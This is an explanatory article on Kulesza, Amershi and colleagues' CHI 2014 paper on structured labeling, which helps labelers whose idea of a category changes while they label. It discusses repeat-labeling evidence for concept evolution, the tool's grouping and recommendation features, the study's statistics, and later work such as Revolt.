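# Structured Labeling for Concept Evolution in Machine Learning (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, CHI 2014)

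## What is concept evolution, and how do we know it happens?

Concept evolution is the change in a person's idea of a category while they are sorting examples into it. The term, in this sense, comes from *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, a paper by Todd Kulesza, Saleema Amershi, Rich Caruana, Danyel Fisher and Denis Charles. It was published at CHI 2014, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on human factors in computing. The paper is about labeling, the work of assigning each example to a category so that a program can learn from it. It also presents structured labeling, a tool for people whose ideas change as they work.

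A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail. A person labels a set of examples, and a learning algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces those labels from measurable features of the items, such as the words on a web page. The rule then has to work on unlabeled pages, which is possible only if pages with similar features belong in the same category. Suppose a labeler puts one seed catalogue under "gardening" and a nearly identical one under "not gardening". A rule based on the words cannot fit both labels unless it uses some accidental difference between the two pages, and it will then fail on the next catalogue. Inconsistent labels also make accuracy measurements less reliable, because developers usually test a classifier against more labels from the same source.

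### A change in the labeler's mind

Kulesza and colleagues define concept evolution as "the changing nature of a person's underlying concept", where the concept is the labeler's abstract notion of a class, such as spam email or travel-related web pages. The definition covers both forming that notion for the first time and changing it later. *Machine Teaching* (2017), which borrows the term, likewise describes the labeler's notion of the class as "defined and refined over time".

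Concept evolution can produce bad data even when the labeler does nothing wrong. In an invented example, a woman is collecting web pages about gardening. After fifty easy pages, she reaches a shop that sells garden furniture and labels it "yes". Over the next thirty pages she sees several more shops, selling sheds, barbecues and patio heaters, and realizes that she wanted pages about growing plants. She rejects shops from then on but doesn't change the first shop's label. Each label matched her idea of the category when she gave it, but the training set now contains similar shops with opposite labels.

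A careless mistake differs from concept evolution because the labeler's concept hasn't changed. She would recognize the label as wrong if she saw it again. Attention checks and rest help prevent careless mistakes, but a labeler whose concept has changed needs a way to find the earlier labels that no longer fit it.

Concept evolution can happen to one person working alone, with no guidelines except her own intentions, and make her labels inconsistent. Disagreement between labelers is a different problem, and it often occurs even when each labeler is consistent. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017), a paper on labeling by online crowds, identifies one cause of such disagreement as incomplete or ambiguous guidelines, which leave different workers to interpret the same concept differently.

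Concept drift, an older term in machine learning, means that the data changes over time. Kulesza and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends interesting news. The reader's idea of "interesting" may stay the same for years while the news changes every day. Engineers usually deal with drift by discarding old data or giving it less weight, often with a moving time window. Kulesza and colleagues point out that these methods don't help a person work out what they mean by the category.

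In research on data streams, "concept evolution" has a different meaning. It refers to the appearance of a class that the classifier has never seen, such as a new type of network attack, which can happen without anyone changing their mind.

### Labeling the same pages twice

If a person's target concept changes over time, they should sometimes label the same item differently on two occasions. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues tested this by having nine machine learning experts label the same 200 web pages in two sessions, four weeks apart. Amershi (2016) reports the results in *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, a talk on this and related work. On average, the experts gave the same label both times to 81.7% of the pages, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points across experts. For six of the nine, the labels changed significantly by a chi-square test of symmetry. According to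 its abstract, the paper includes five experiments, one of them a controlled lab study of the tool, but the repeat-labeling study is the one that bears directly on how common concept evolution is.

The average expert kept about 163 of 200 labels and changed about 37. A classifier that perfectly reproduced someone's first-session labels would therefore match only 81.7% of that person's second-session labels, on average. With only nine people and that much spread between them, the true average could be about five points higher or lower. Even if it were five points higher, the average person would change about 26 labels out of 200.

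Still, the percentage alone is weak evidence for concept evolution. A labeler whose concept never changes might still mislabel one page in ten at random in each session. With two categories, a page's two labels would differ whenever exactly one was a mistake, which has a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. Her consistency would then be 82%. Carelessness at that rate, which is not absurd for a dull task, could produce the reported percentage. The test of symmetry therefore matters more than the average.

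### What the symmetry test adds

The test uses only the labels that changed, and compares the number that went each way. Here is an invented labeler with two categories and 37 changes:

| | Second session: yes | Second session: no |
|---|---|---|
| First session: yes | 60 | 30 |
| First session: no | 7 | 103 |

The statistic is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*), where *b* is the number of changes from yes to no and *c* is the number from no to yes. Here it is (30 − 7)² / 37 = 14.3. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a value above 3.84 would occur about one time in twenty, and a value as high as 14.3 less than once in five thousand. A second invented labeler also changes 37 labels, but 19 go one way and 18 the other, so her statistic is 1/37, or 0.03. Both women are 81.5% consistent, but only the first shows any sign that her category has moved. With more than two categories, the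 statistic is the sum of the same fraction for every pair of categories, and the cut-off is higher.

Random slips should change about as many labels from yes to no as from no to yes, even when one category is much larger than the other. For example, a labeler might sort 200 pages twice, 40 of which belong under "yes" and 160 under "no", and mislabel a random tenth of them each time. A "no" page that she mislabels only in the second session changes from no to yes, and one that she mislabels only in the first changes from yes to no. These are equally likely, and the same is true of the "yes" pages, so she can expect 18 changes in each direction.

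Slips are therefore unlikely to explain six significant results out of nine. At the usual 5% level, we would expect only about 0.5 false positives from nine labelers whose concept hadn't changed.

One weakness of this argument is that it assumes the labeler is equally careless in both sessions. Suppose instead that her idea of gardening stays the same, but she mislabels 5% of the pages in the first session and 15% in the second, perhaps because she is bored with pages she has seen before. Most pages are "no" pages, so most of the new mistakes turn a "no" into a "yes". On average she would make about 12 changes from yes to no and 24 from no to yes, which is close to the cut-off for significance.

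A one-way shift could also come from a labeler who simply became stricter, and the test cannot tell the difference. Whether this is a problem for the paper depends on what "stricter" means. A person who used to accept any page that mentions plants, and now accepts only pages mainly about growing them, has changed the boundary of the category, which is concept evolution by the paper's own definition. But someone can also reject more borderline pages because of a bad mood that day, and that is hard to describe as refining a concept. To separate the two, one would have to look at which pages changed labels. If borderline pages of every kind went from yes to no, the labeler became stricter in general. If the garden shops changed together and the other borderline pages kept their labels, the labeler made a decision about shops in particular.

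The test can also miss real changes. If a labeler starts excluding furniture shops and including pages on houseplants, as many pages may move out as in, and the statistic will be near zero. So the three experts without a significant result may also have changed their minds. Six of nine is best read as the number of people whose labels shifted overall in one direction. A changed concept is the most natural explanation for such a shift, but not the only one.

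### How often people contradict themselves

Later researchers have measured the same thing under the name intra-annotator agreement, mostly in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 NLP papers and found only 56 that reported it. In many of those, annotators gave the repeat labels in the same session as the originals, when they may still have remembered their answers.

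Abercrombie and colleagues ran their own experiment, with more people and a wider range of tasks than the 2014 study. Sixteen crowd workers labeled 200 short texts, then labeled them again two weeks later. There were 50 texts for each of four tasks: spotting offensive language, judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and deciding whether a word refers to something. The workers repeated their own labels 74.2% of the time, while two different workers agreed 66.7% of the time. Earlier labelers had disagreed on the chosen texts, so workers would probably be more consistent on ordinary material. Abercrombie and colleagues also concede that inattention may explain some of the inconsistency. But every worker repeated between 67.5% and 81.5% of their own labels, so it is unlikely that a few careless people account for the low average.

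They then tried to separate the causes. They expected people to disagree with themselves about ambiguous texts, but only with others about texts that were a matter of opinion. Two researchers marked texts as ambiguous, subjective or straightforward, but the marks had no significant relation to either kind of agreement, and the researchers could barely agree on them. A shifting idea, a difference of opinion and a hard example are much harder to tell apart in a set of labels than in theory.

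An earlier experiment found almost the same level of consistency. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked 22 bilingual people to label hateful language twice, two to eight weeks apart, and found 74.5% consistency, with individuals ranging from 20.0% to 91.6%. The participants had only a short definition and two examples to go by, so they had to decide for themselves most of what counted as hateful.

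People can be almost perfectly consistent when rules determine the answer. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes one expert who marked up the grammar of medieval Latin documents. When phrases recurred weeks or months later, the expert's decisions matched 99.3% to 100% of the time. The documents are formulaic and the phrases nearly identical, and the author calls these figures an upper bound. Ratings on a scale can also be quite consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the same pairs of texts again after a delay, and their ratings changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. The rate at which people contradict themselves therefore varies, and the 18% in the 2014 study is specific to web pages and the categories those experts had in mind.

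### Which way the labels move

For concept evolution, the direction of label changes matters more than their number, but fewer studies report it. One that does is *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), a study of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers. Two of its authors each marked 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying or legitimate, with further options for uses they were unsure about or could not read. They worked in two batches, each with 40 hidden repeats. One gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats, and the other to 67. The first moved three uses into "annoying" and four out of it, so the changes were nearly balanced. The second moved two in and none out, which is too few to show a direction.

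That looks like noise around a fixed idea, but the second labeler found 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labeled on a different day. The hidden repeats could not reveal a change between batches, because each came from the same batch as its original. The rise across the whole task is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), so it may be due to chance. Still, because a labeler's idea may change over time, a gap of four weeks, as in the 2014 study, is a tougher test than a gap of an hour.

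Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared one expert's readings of three Sumerian myths. The expert read each myth three times, five weeks to ten months apart, each time dividing it into segments and giving each segment one of seven labels, such as "contact" or "disruption". Shvets measured agreement between readings with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 for the segment boundaries but only from 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels, even though the expert had invented the labels and so is unlikely to have misunderstood them. In two of the myths, the expert tended to use much the same sequence of labels each time but to start a given label one step earlier or later. The study covers only one reader, and Shvets noticed this pattern before designing the test for it.

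The best recent evidence comes from *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-five labelers read AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and marked which of 20 techniques the person was using. Each labeler did 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again from scratch. They kept about 65% of their labels, averaged across the techniques. The total number of labels hardly changed (1,821 before, 1,816 after), so the group had not become stricter or more lenient overall. But the vague technique "liking" lost a quarter of its labels, while "labeling", which Markiewicz and colleagues regard as more specific, gained 46%. The most common single substitution was "labeling" for "liking".

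This is close to what Kulesza and colleagues described, where people's categories change as they work through examples. In interviews, labelers said that the boundaries between similar techniques had become clearer with practice, though they could not explain all of their changes. Markiewicz and colleagues interpret the shift as a sign of growing competence. Language models given the later labels as examples did score slightly higher, 0.536 against 0.521, on a measure of overlap with the labels for the other dialogues. However, the organizers had held a question-and-answer session after the first 30 dialogues. They discussed no specific texts, but some of the change may come from their answers and not from the 175 dialogues in between.

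## How does structured labeling work?

In traditional labeling, a person puts items one at a time into a few fixed categories. Amershi gives the example of sorting pictures into "Cat" and "Not Cat". The screen shows a picture, the question "Is this a Cat?" and a box for each category with a running total. After seven pictures, the labeler can see that she has put four in one box and three in the other. If her idea of a cat has changed since the second picture, nothing on the screen shows her where she put that picture.

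Structured labeling keeps the fixed categories but lets the labeler make any number of groups inside them. Kulesza and colleagues give "yes", "no" and "could be" as typical categories. Each page still belongs to exactly one category, so a learning algorithm can use the labels as usual.

### Sorting pages into groups

*A New Paradigm for Building Machine Learning Systems* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that shows what groups are for. Someone labeling pages for a gardening classifier first counts the pages of botanical gardens as gardening, then decides that they don't belong. The details that follow are invented, but Kulesza and colleagues' tool allows all the steps.

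Her first page explains how to prune roses. It appears at the top left of the screen, with the categories and their groups on the right. She drags it to "yes". A few pages later she gets the home page of a botanical garden, with opening hours and a map. She isn't sure this is the same kind of thing as pruning advice, but a keen gardener would probably want to see it. Thumbnails at the bottom left show similar pages in the dataset, and several are also for botanical gardens. So she starts a new group under "yes" and tags it "botanical gardens". When the next such page arrives, she drags it into the group, which also labels it "yes".

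The thumbnails help her decide whether a new group is worth making. Without them she couldn't know whether an odd page was a one-off, and a group for a single page is mostly wasted effort. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), a survey that Kulesza co-wrote, cites research suggesting that people put effort into such tools only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort. Amershi's talk presents the similar items as part of the assisted version of the tool, so the simplest version may not have had them.

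The group's thumbnails show the labeler which pages she put together, and its tag helps her remember why. She could tag the same twelve pages "botanical gardens" or "nice days out", and whether a page about a castle with a rose garden belongs with them would depend on which she had in mind.

"Could be" is for pages she isn't ready to decide on. Suppose she reaches a page about a television show in which designers redo people's gardens. If she could only choose "yes" or "no", she would have to guess, and her guess would later look like any other label. Putting the page under "could be" lets her find it again once she has seen more examples. To train a yes/no classifier, someone eventually has to move these pages to "yes" or "no" or leave them out of the training set.

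### Changing a decision later

After 150 pages, our labeler has seen 20 botanical garden pages, most of them about ticket prices, cafés and wedding hire. She decides that "gardening" should mean growing plants. With traditional labeling, she would have to look through all of her "yes" pages, perhaps 70 of them, to find the 20 and change each one, and she could easily miss a few. Simard and colleagues call this relabeling "a huge burden on the teacher", where "teacher" means the person who labels.

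With structured labeling, a labeler who drags a group of 20 pages from "yes" to "no" changes all 20 labels at once. Simard and colleagues say that people can manipulate sub-concepts, such as botanical gardens within gardening, in "constant time", meaning that moving a group of 2,000 pages would take no longer than moving a group of 20.

This works neatly only if the group matches the new decision. Three of the 20 pages might explain how to grow orchids at home, which still counts as gardening under her new definition. She would have to split those pages off first, and could then merge them with a group of growing advice under "yes". The split would take longer if she had put the botanical gardens in a broad group called "places to visit", together with plant nurseries that she still wants to accept. If she had never grouped the pages, she would be no better off than with traditional labeling.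 She can also delete a group when the distinction turns out not to matter.

So the tool helps most with distinctions that the labeler draws before she knows she will need them. This may not be too hard, because hesitating over a page is a fairly good sign that she might change her mind about pages of that kind, and in the example she hesitated over the first botanical garden. The tool will be less useful when she changes her mind about pages that once seemed obvious, because she is likely to have put those into one large pile.

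Simard and colleagues point out that the groups also document the labeler's decisions for other people on the same project. In their scenario, these sub-concepts don't benefit the learning algorithm. Amershi notes that the structure provides extra information, such as how accurate a classifier is on each group. For example, a developer might discover that a classifier with 95% accuracy overall misclassifies half of the botanical gardens. Both views can be right, because a developer can use the groups to find problems even when the algorithm receives only "yes" and "no" labels.

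### What the assisted version adds

Kulesza and colleagues also built a second version of the tool, called assisted structured labeling. It shows an automatic summary of each group's contents below the labeler's tag, and black squares to indicate how many items the group holds. When a new page arrives, the software recommends a group for it and marks that group with an animation and a yellow star.

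These features are meant for a labeler who has made more groups than she can remember. She might have a "botanical gardens" group under "yes", forget about it, and start a "public gardens" group under "no" for much the same pages. Her labels would be inconsistent even though each group looked sensible. A star on the older group would alert her to the conflict. The summaries can also show her that a group's contents no longer fit its tag.

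A patent, *Structured labeling to facilitate concept evolution in machine learning* (US 10,318,572 B2), gives more detail about how such software could work. The software summarizes a group by finding search terms associated with its pages and offering at least one as a description. It recommends a group for a new page by measuring how similar the page is to individual pages or to whole groups. The patent lists term frequency-inverse document frequency, cosine similarity and shortest link for this measurement. The main claims of the 2015 application with the same title cover groups, tags and summaries but don't mention these measures.

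The granted claims require "at least one of" the three, so they cover several designs, and we can't tell from them which one the study's prototype used. But the three fit together naturally, and the next part describes one way to combine them.

### How software can choose a group

Term frequency-inverse document frequency, or tf-idf, is a way of turning a page into a list of numbers, one for each word. A word gets a high number if it appears often on this page but on few other pages. A common formula is

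tf-idf = *f* × log(*N* / *n*),

where *f* is the number of times the word appears on the page, *N* is the number of pages in the dataset, and *n* is the number of pages that contain the word.

Suppose there are 1,000 pages. "Garden" appears on 500 of them, while "tickets" and "compost" appear on 100 each. With base-10 logarithms, each use of "garden" counts for log(1,000/500), or about 0.3, and each use of "tickets" or "compost" counts for log(1,000/100), which is 1. A new page with ten uses of "garden", four of "tickets" and none of "compost" becomes the list (3, 4, 0).

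Cosine similarity compares two such lists. If they are *a* and *b*, the formula is

cosine = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (|*a*| × |*b*|),

where |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squares of *a*'s numbers. The result is 1 when two pages use words in the same proportions and 0 when they have no words in common. The length of the pages makes no difference.

Now suppose the labeler has two groups of two pages each. One of the botanical garden pages is for visitors, and the other is a news item about the garden's compost heap.

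| Page | Group | Garden, tickets, compost (tf-idf) | Cosine with new page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor information | Botanical gardens | (3, 3, 0) | 0.99 |
| Compost news | Botanical gardens | (3, 0, 4) | 0.36 |
| Weekend course | Gardening classes | (3, 2, 2) | 0.82 |
| Evening course | Gardening classes | (3, 1, 2) | 0.69 |

For the visitor page, the similarity is (3×3 + 4×3 + 0×0) / (5 × 4.24) = 21 / 21.2 = 0.99. The compost page shows why the weighting is useful. With raw word counts, (10, 4, 0) and (10, 0, 4), its similarity to the new page would be 0.86, because both pages use "garden" so often. With tf-idf, it is only 0.36.

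To compare a page with a group, the software uses the shortest link, a term from cluster analysis for the distance between an item and the group's nearest member. A group's score is therefore the highest cosine between the page and any member of the group, so "botanical gardens" scores highest, 0.99 to 0.82. If the software used the average for each group instead, "gardening classes" would score highest, 0.76 to 0.67.

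Shortest link suits groups that contain different kinds of pages, since one close match is enough. But a single misplaced page can lead to wrong recommendations. If the labeler accidentally drops a botanical garden's visitor page into "gardening classes", the software may recommend that group for the next botanical garden page. Under any rule, some group always has the highest score, so unless the software also requires a minimum score, it will put a star on an existing group even when the page needs a new one.

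### Earlier work on organizing and revising

The design draws on research about sensemaking, which means organizing information for use in a task. According to *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik, Pirolli and Card, 1993), which Kulesza and colleagues cite, people choose a way to represent what they know, try to fit information into it, and look for a better representation when too much is left over. A labeler who splits a group because three pages don't fit is doing this on a small scale. Kulesza and colleagues also cite a 2010 paper, co-written by Fisher, about software that helps people sort items into clusters.

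The case for letting people revise comes partly from CueFlik. *Designing for End User Interactive Concept Learning in CueFlik* (2016) describes it as a system for re-ranking web image search results by their visual characteristics. The user labels some images as positive or negative examples of what she wants, and CueFlik learns a rule and reorders the rest. In *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* (2010), Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues tested a version with undo and redo, label removal, and a visual history for comparing earlier models and returning to them.

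People used these features when they had them. According to *Power to the People*, they built better models in the same time, even though they performed more actions. One participant said that working without revision "felt a little like typing on a keyboard without a backspace key". The 2010 paper's summary, however, reports the improvement only "for difficult concepts". This makes sense, because someone who gets an easy concept right the first time has little to revise.

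The CueFlik result supports structured labeling only indirectly. CueFlik users could see how their labels affected the model, so they could remove a label because it made the results worse. In structured labeling, people revise a label because they notice for themselves that it no longer matches their idea of the concept. But the CueFlik study shows that people are willing to revise labels if the software makes it easy, and structured labeling depends on this.

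### Can a recommendation change the labeler's mind?

A labeler who is still working out what she means by "gardening" may be easy to influence. Every group is inside a category, so a star on a group also suggests a "yes" or "no" answer. Suppose "botanical gardens" is now under "no", and a new page from a botanical garden teaches visitors to take cuttings. The star appears on that group because the new page shares many words with the pages already there. If the labeler accepts the suggestion without much thought, she rejects a page about growing plants, and the shared words have slightly changed what she counts as gardening.

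*Power to the People* describes something similar in music. Students built gesture-controlled instruments by giving a program called the Wekinator examples of gestures and the sounds they should produce. Some of them changed their goals to match what the program seemed able to learn. A student may be happy with a different instrument, but if a labeler's category shifts toward whatever the software finds easy to recognize, the classifier may look accurate while recognizing a different category from the one she wanted.

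Other evidence favors suggestions. The same survey describes two studies by Rosenthal and Dey in which people labeled data such as emails and recordings of physical activity. They were most accurate when the system showed them enough context along with its own prediction. But measuring accuracy requires a correct answer, and there may not be one yet when the labeler is inventing the category. In that case, one can measure only her consistency, which she could increase simply by accepting every recommendation.

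The tool's design partly answers this worry. Amershi says the recommendations are meant to improve label consistency, and the labeler can still choose another group or start a new one. The software also recommends only groups that she made herself, so it mostly steers her toward her own earlier decisions. It is therefore unlikely to impose someone else's idea of gardening on her, though it could make her hold on to her first idea for longer. In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Kulesza and their co-authors accept that learning systems influence their users, and call for more study of how they can do so appropriately. Researchers could study this in structured labeling by putting the star on the second-best group for a random selection of pages and counting how often labelers follow it into a different category.

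## Did structured labeling make people more consistent?

In a controlled lab study, Kulesza and colleagues compared traditional labeling with the plain and assisted versions of their tool. Amershi reports that with structured labeling, people revised their labels significantly more and labeled more consistently, and that they preferred it to traditional labeling. They also used the groups, although a labeler in a hurry could have put everything into one group per category.

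Amershi gives chi-square values of 6.53 for label consistency, 12 for the number of groups and 20.19 for the number of revisions. Each has two degrees of freedom, which fits a comparison of three versions. The probability of getting a value of at least *x* by chance is then e^(−*x*/2), which is 3.8% for consistency, about 0.25% for groups and 0.004% for revisions.

So the result for consistency passes the usual 5% threshold even if its value is the smallest of the three. In that case it would be less convincing, because running three tests raises the chance that at least one passes by luck, and a common correction would lower the threshold to 1.7%. The result for groups matters least because traditional labeling has no groups inside its categories, so some difference was almost certain.

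### What a difference between three versions means

A common test for comparing three versions that the same people have used is Friedman's, and an invented example shows what such a test can and can't tell us. Twelve people try all three versions. For each person, we give 1 point to the version with the least consistent labels, 2 to the next and 3 to the most consistent. The totals are 16 for traditional labeling, 26 for structured and 30 for assisted. With *n* people, *k* versions and totals *R*, the statistic is

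12 / (*n* × *k* × (*k* + 1)) × (sum of *R*²) − 3 × *n* × (*k* + 1).

Here it is 1,832/12 − 144, or 8.67, which would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time.

The statistic of 8.67 shows that the versions differ somewhere, but not which one did best, because it would be the same if the totals for structured and assisted labeling were swapped. Amershi reports in a summary that structured labeling did better than traditional labeling. Finding out whether the recommendations and summaries added anything to plain grouping requires a direct comparison of structured and assisted labeling. This matters in practice because anyone can add groups and tags to a labeling screen, while recommendations need software that can measure how similar two pages are.

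The statistic is also a poor measure of the size of the improvement, because Friedman's test uses only the order of each person's three results. A labeler who was one percentage point more consistent with the tool counts as much as one who was thirty points more consistent.

### How to measure consistency

People label consistently if they give similar pages the same label, so measuring consistency requires comparing their labels with some record of which pages are similar. Kulesza and colleagues probably used the adjusted Rand index, since they cite two papers on it, one about using it to evaluate classifiers. The index measures how well two ways of dividing up the same items agree, after correcting for chance.

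The index works with pairs of items. Suppose a labeler has sorted ten pages, five from botanical gardens and five from garden shops:

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Botanical gardens | 4 | 1 |
| Garden shops | 1 | 4 |

Ten pages make 45 pairs. In 20 of these, both pages are of the same kind, and in 20, both pages have the same label. In 12 pairs, both things are true: six pairs of botanical gardens under "yes" and six pairs of shops under "no". If she had assigned the same number of "yes" and "no" labels at random, we would expect 20 × 20 / 45, or 8.9, such pairs. The formula is

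adjusted Rand index = (*S* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*),

where *S* is the number of pairs that match in both ways, *E* is the number expected by chance, and *M* is the average of the two totals, here 20. Her score is (12 − 8.9) / (20 − 8.9), or 0.28. A perfect match scores 1, and random labels score about 0.

Someone who followed a simple rule on eight pages out of ten would score only 0.28. The score is that low because tossing a coin would match the rule on about five pages, and a single page labeled against the rule counts as a mismatch with every other page of its kind.

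The index can also give a low score to a perfectly consistent person. Suppose a labeler sees four pages of growing advice, four from botanical gardens and four from shops, and accepts all but the shop pages. She has labeled pages of the same kind the same way, but she scores only 0.52 because her labels put together two kinds that the reference keeps apart. This could distort a comparison between people who draw the category's boundary in different places, but not one between people who sort the same pages with the same idea in mind.

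Deciding which pages are similar is a harder problem. If researchers group the pages themselves, the measure of consistency depends on the distinctions they choose. For example, a labeler might accept pages for botanical gardens that teach gardening and reject pages for those that only sell tickets. That rule is sensible, but the measure would count her as inconsistent if the researchers had put all botanical gardens in one group.

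Asking people to label the same pages twice avoids this problem, since a page is always similar to itself. But repeat labeling, which Abercrombie and colleagues recommend for quality control, is a poor test of a tool that encourages people to change their minds. Someone who works out what she wants in the first session and applies her new idea in the second would look less consistent than someone who never thought about it. For training a classifier, the important thing is that her final labels agree with each other.

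### Consistent labels can still be wrong

The adjusted Rand index doesn't depend on the names of the categories. A labeler who put every botanical garden under "no" and every shop under "yes" would score a perfect 1, even if she wanted the opposite. Any measure of consistency has some form of this limitation, because a person can apply a bad definition consistently.

More consistent labels can even produce a worse classifier. Suppose the labeler wants the classifier to reject garden shops, and the training set contains 20 of them. With traditional labeling, she carelessly accepts six and rejects 14. A learning algorithm that follows the majority will still reject garden shops. With structured labeling, she puts all 20 in one group under "yes" early on and never looks at it again. Her labels are consistent, but the classifier will accept garden shops. Scattered mistakes tend to cancel out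 when there are enough examples, but a learning algorithm will reproduce a consistent mistake.

The best reply to this is that an experimenter can hardly call a participant's labels wrong when the participant alone decides what "gardening" means. A participant who notices that a group is wrong can also correct it more easily than 20 scattered pages. The reply is weaker when a company has written guidelines for its labelers, because their labels can then violate those guidelines.

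### Do more revisions mean better decisions?

People may have revised their labels more simply because the tool made revising easier, whether or not the revisions helped. The size of the increase also depends on how revisions were counted. If moving a group of 20 pages counted as 20 revisions, one reconsideration would look like 20.

The results for revisions and consistency are more persuasive together than either is alone, because people who moved pages around for no good reason would be unlikely to end up with more consistent labels. But the revisions may not have caused the improvement. Amershi credits the tool with making earlier decisions visible and helping people remember them, which could help a labeler get a page right the first time. Comparing people's first labels with their final ones could help separate the two explanations. If the first labels were already more consistent than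 those from traditional labeling, better memory of earlier decisions explains at least part of the improvement.

A later experiment shows that people can revise repeatedly without improving their results. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), 20 people wrote instructions for a language model that labeled data for them, and revised the instructions over several rounds without access to the correct answers. After four rounds, labeling accuracy had risen for nine people, fallen for ten and stayed the same for one. Average accuracy hardly changed over the first two revisions, going from 52.0% to 52.8% for the half who reviewed 50 items per round and from 56.4% to 55.6% for the half who reviewed ten.

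These participants were revising instructions to a model, so a good change of mind could fail because the model applied the new instructions incorrectly. A labeler who moves a page herself doesn't have that problem. The experiment is still a useful warning because its participants, like someone refining a category alone, had to judge from the examples in front of them whether a change was an improvement.

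The number of examples may make a difference. After the first revision, five of the ten people who reviewed 50 items had improved on their initial accuracy, compared with two of the ten who reviewed ten items. The samples are too small to show this reliably, but the pattern makes sense, because someone who has seen only a few botanical gardens doesn't know much about what she is including or leaving out. Structured labeling might help by letting her group pages of one kind and look at them all before she decides.

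*Prompting in the Dark* also reports that people's labels became more similar to each other when they could see the model's explanations. The 2014 study instead measured how consistent each person's own labels were. Agreement that comes from reading a model's explanations is not evidence that the labels are better.

### Whether the extra work pays off

Grouping takes effort. If choosing a group adds three seconds per page, labeling 200 pages takes ten minutes longer. If the labeler later changes her mind about a group of 20 pages, and finding and relabeling each one separately would have taken ten seconds, the group saves her a little over three minutes. She would have to change her mind about three such groups to recover the ten minutes.

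This calculation assumes that she would do the relabeling either way, which is doubtful. Many people would leave the 20 old pages alone rather than hunt for them, and would apply the new rule only from the next page on. For them, the tool adds ten minutes of work and produces better labels. The extra time is worthwhile if the labels will train a classifier that a company uses for years, but not if the labeler could use it to label another 60 pages that would improve the classifier's accuracy more.

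*FARPLS* (2024) shows the same trade-off with a different tool, built for people who compare recordings of robots doing a task and say which one they prefer. The tool shows them extra information, such as features of the robot's movements and key frames from the video. People who used it were more consistent than those with a simpler system, but they took significantly longer (p = 0.0017) because they had more to look at. They spent less time on each pair as the experiment went on, so some of the extra time may come from learning the task and the tool. A short experiment could therefore exaggerate how much a tool slows down an experienced user.

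It is hard to predict whether structured labeling would help more or less in a longer project. In a single lab session, people can probably remember many of their decisions without help. After two weeks they will have forgotten most of them, and a tag such as "botanical gardens, visitor pages only" becomes much more useful. They will also have more groups to search through, some of which will overlap, so a short session may understate the value of the assisted version's recommendations. But people who are willing to tag groups for an hour in front of a researcher may stop doing it by the third day.

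The same caution applies to preference. Participants said they liked structured labeling better, which is a good sign for a tool that takes more work. But someone can prefer the more interesting of two tools in a lab and still choose the quicker one when she has 5,000 pages to label.

### Did the labels produce a better classifier?

Kulesza and colleagues argue that consistency matters because inconsistent labels are bad for machine learning, and Amershi's talk has the motto "Better data makes better machine learning." However, the findings she presents for structured labeling are about the labels and the labelers, and don't include a classifier's accuracy. In the abstract, Kulesza and colleagues likewise claim that people label more consistently, but not that classifiers become more accurate.

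In the same talk, Amershi does report classifier performance for another tool, Feature Insight, which helps people think of features for a classifier to use. People compared examples either as raw data or as visual summaries, and either one at a time or in sets. The resulting classifiers differed significantly in performance (p < .01), and Amershi concludes that the visual summaries led to better features. The corresponding test for structured labeling would be to train one classifier on the labels from each version of the tool and compare their performance.

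The patent *Structured labeling to facilitate concept evolution in machine learning* describes training an algorithm on the labels "to provide an improved machine-learning algorithm", but this is the wording of a legal claim, not an experimental result. In one of its claims, the algorithm learns from the groups as well as the categories. This could help even if people labeled no more consistently, because several narrow groups may be easier for an algorithm to learn than one broad category like "not gardening", which covers everything from castle weddings to patio heaters.

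Measuring a gain in accuracy would take some care. Suppose a classifier is right about 90% of pages, but 10% of the labels used to test it are random mistakes. With two categories, the classifier matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If a better labeling tool halves the mistakes in the test labels, measured accuracy rises to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. A fair comparison would have to test every classifier against the same labels, which should reflect what the labeler wanted once she had made up her mind.

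## What did later work do with the idea?

In structured labeling, the person who labels the examples also decides what the category means. In many larger projects, a requester defines the category and online workers label the examples. Revolt, which Amershi co-wrote in 2017, adapts structured labeling to such projects by having examples grouped first and their labels decided later.

### From one labeler to a crowd

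Revolt has three stages: Vote, Explain and Categorize. Suppose a requester asks for gardening pages and gives the workers no guidelines. In the Vote stage, several workers label each page. They all accept a page on pruning roses, so it needs no more attention. They disagree about a botanical garden's home page, so in the Explain stage they write down their reasons, such as "it's about plants" or "it's a day out". In the Categorize stage, they read one another's reasons and sort the disputed pages into groups. The requester then decides whether the group "botanical gardens" belongs under "yes" or "no".

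Someone labeling alone mostly makes groups for pages she is unsure about. A crowd can also draw attention to pages she would have accepted without hesitation. But Revolt finds an ambiguity only when workers disagree. If they all accept pages about garden furniture and the requester doesn't want them, she won't get a group of those pages to reject.

Chang and colleagues argue that ordinary quality control makes this problem worse. A worker who excludes botanical gardens from the category when most others include them looks careless. A requester who screens out such workers rejects honest work and loses information about where the category is unclear.

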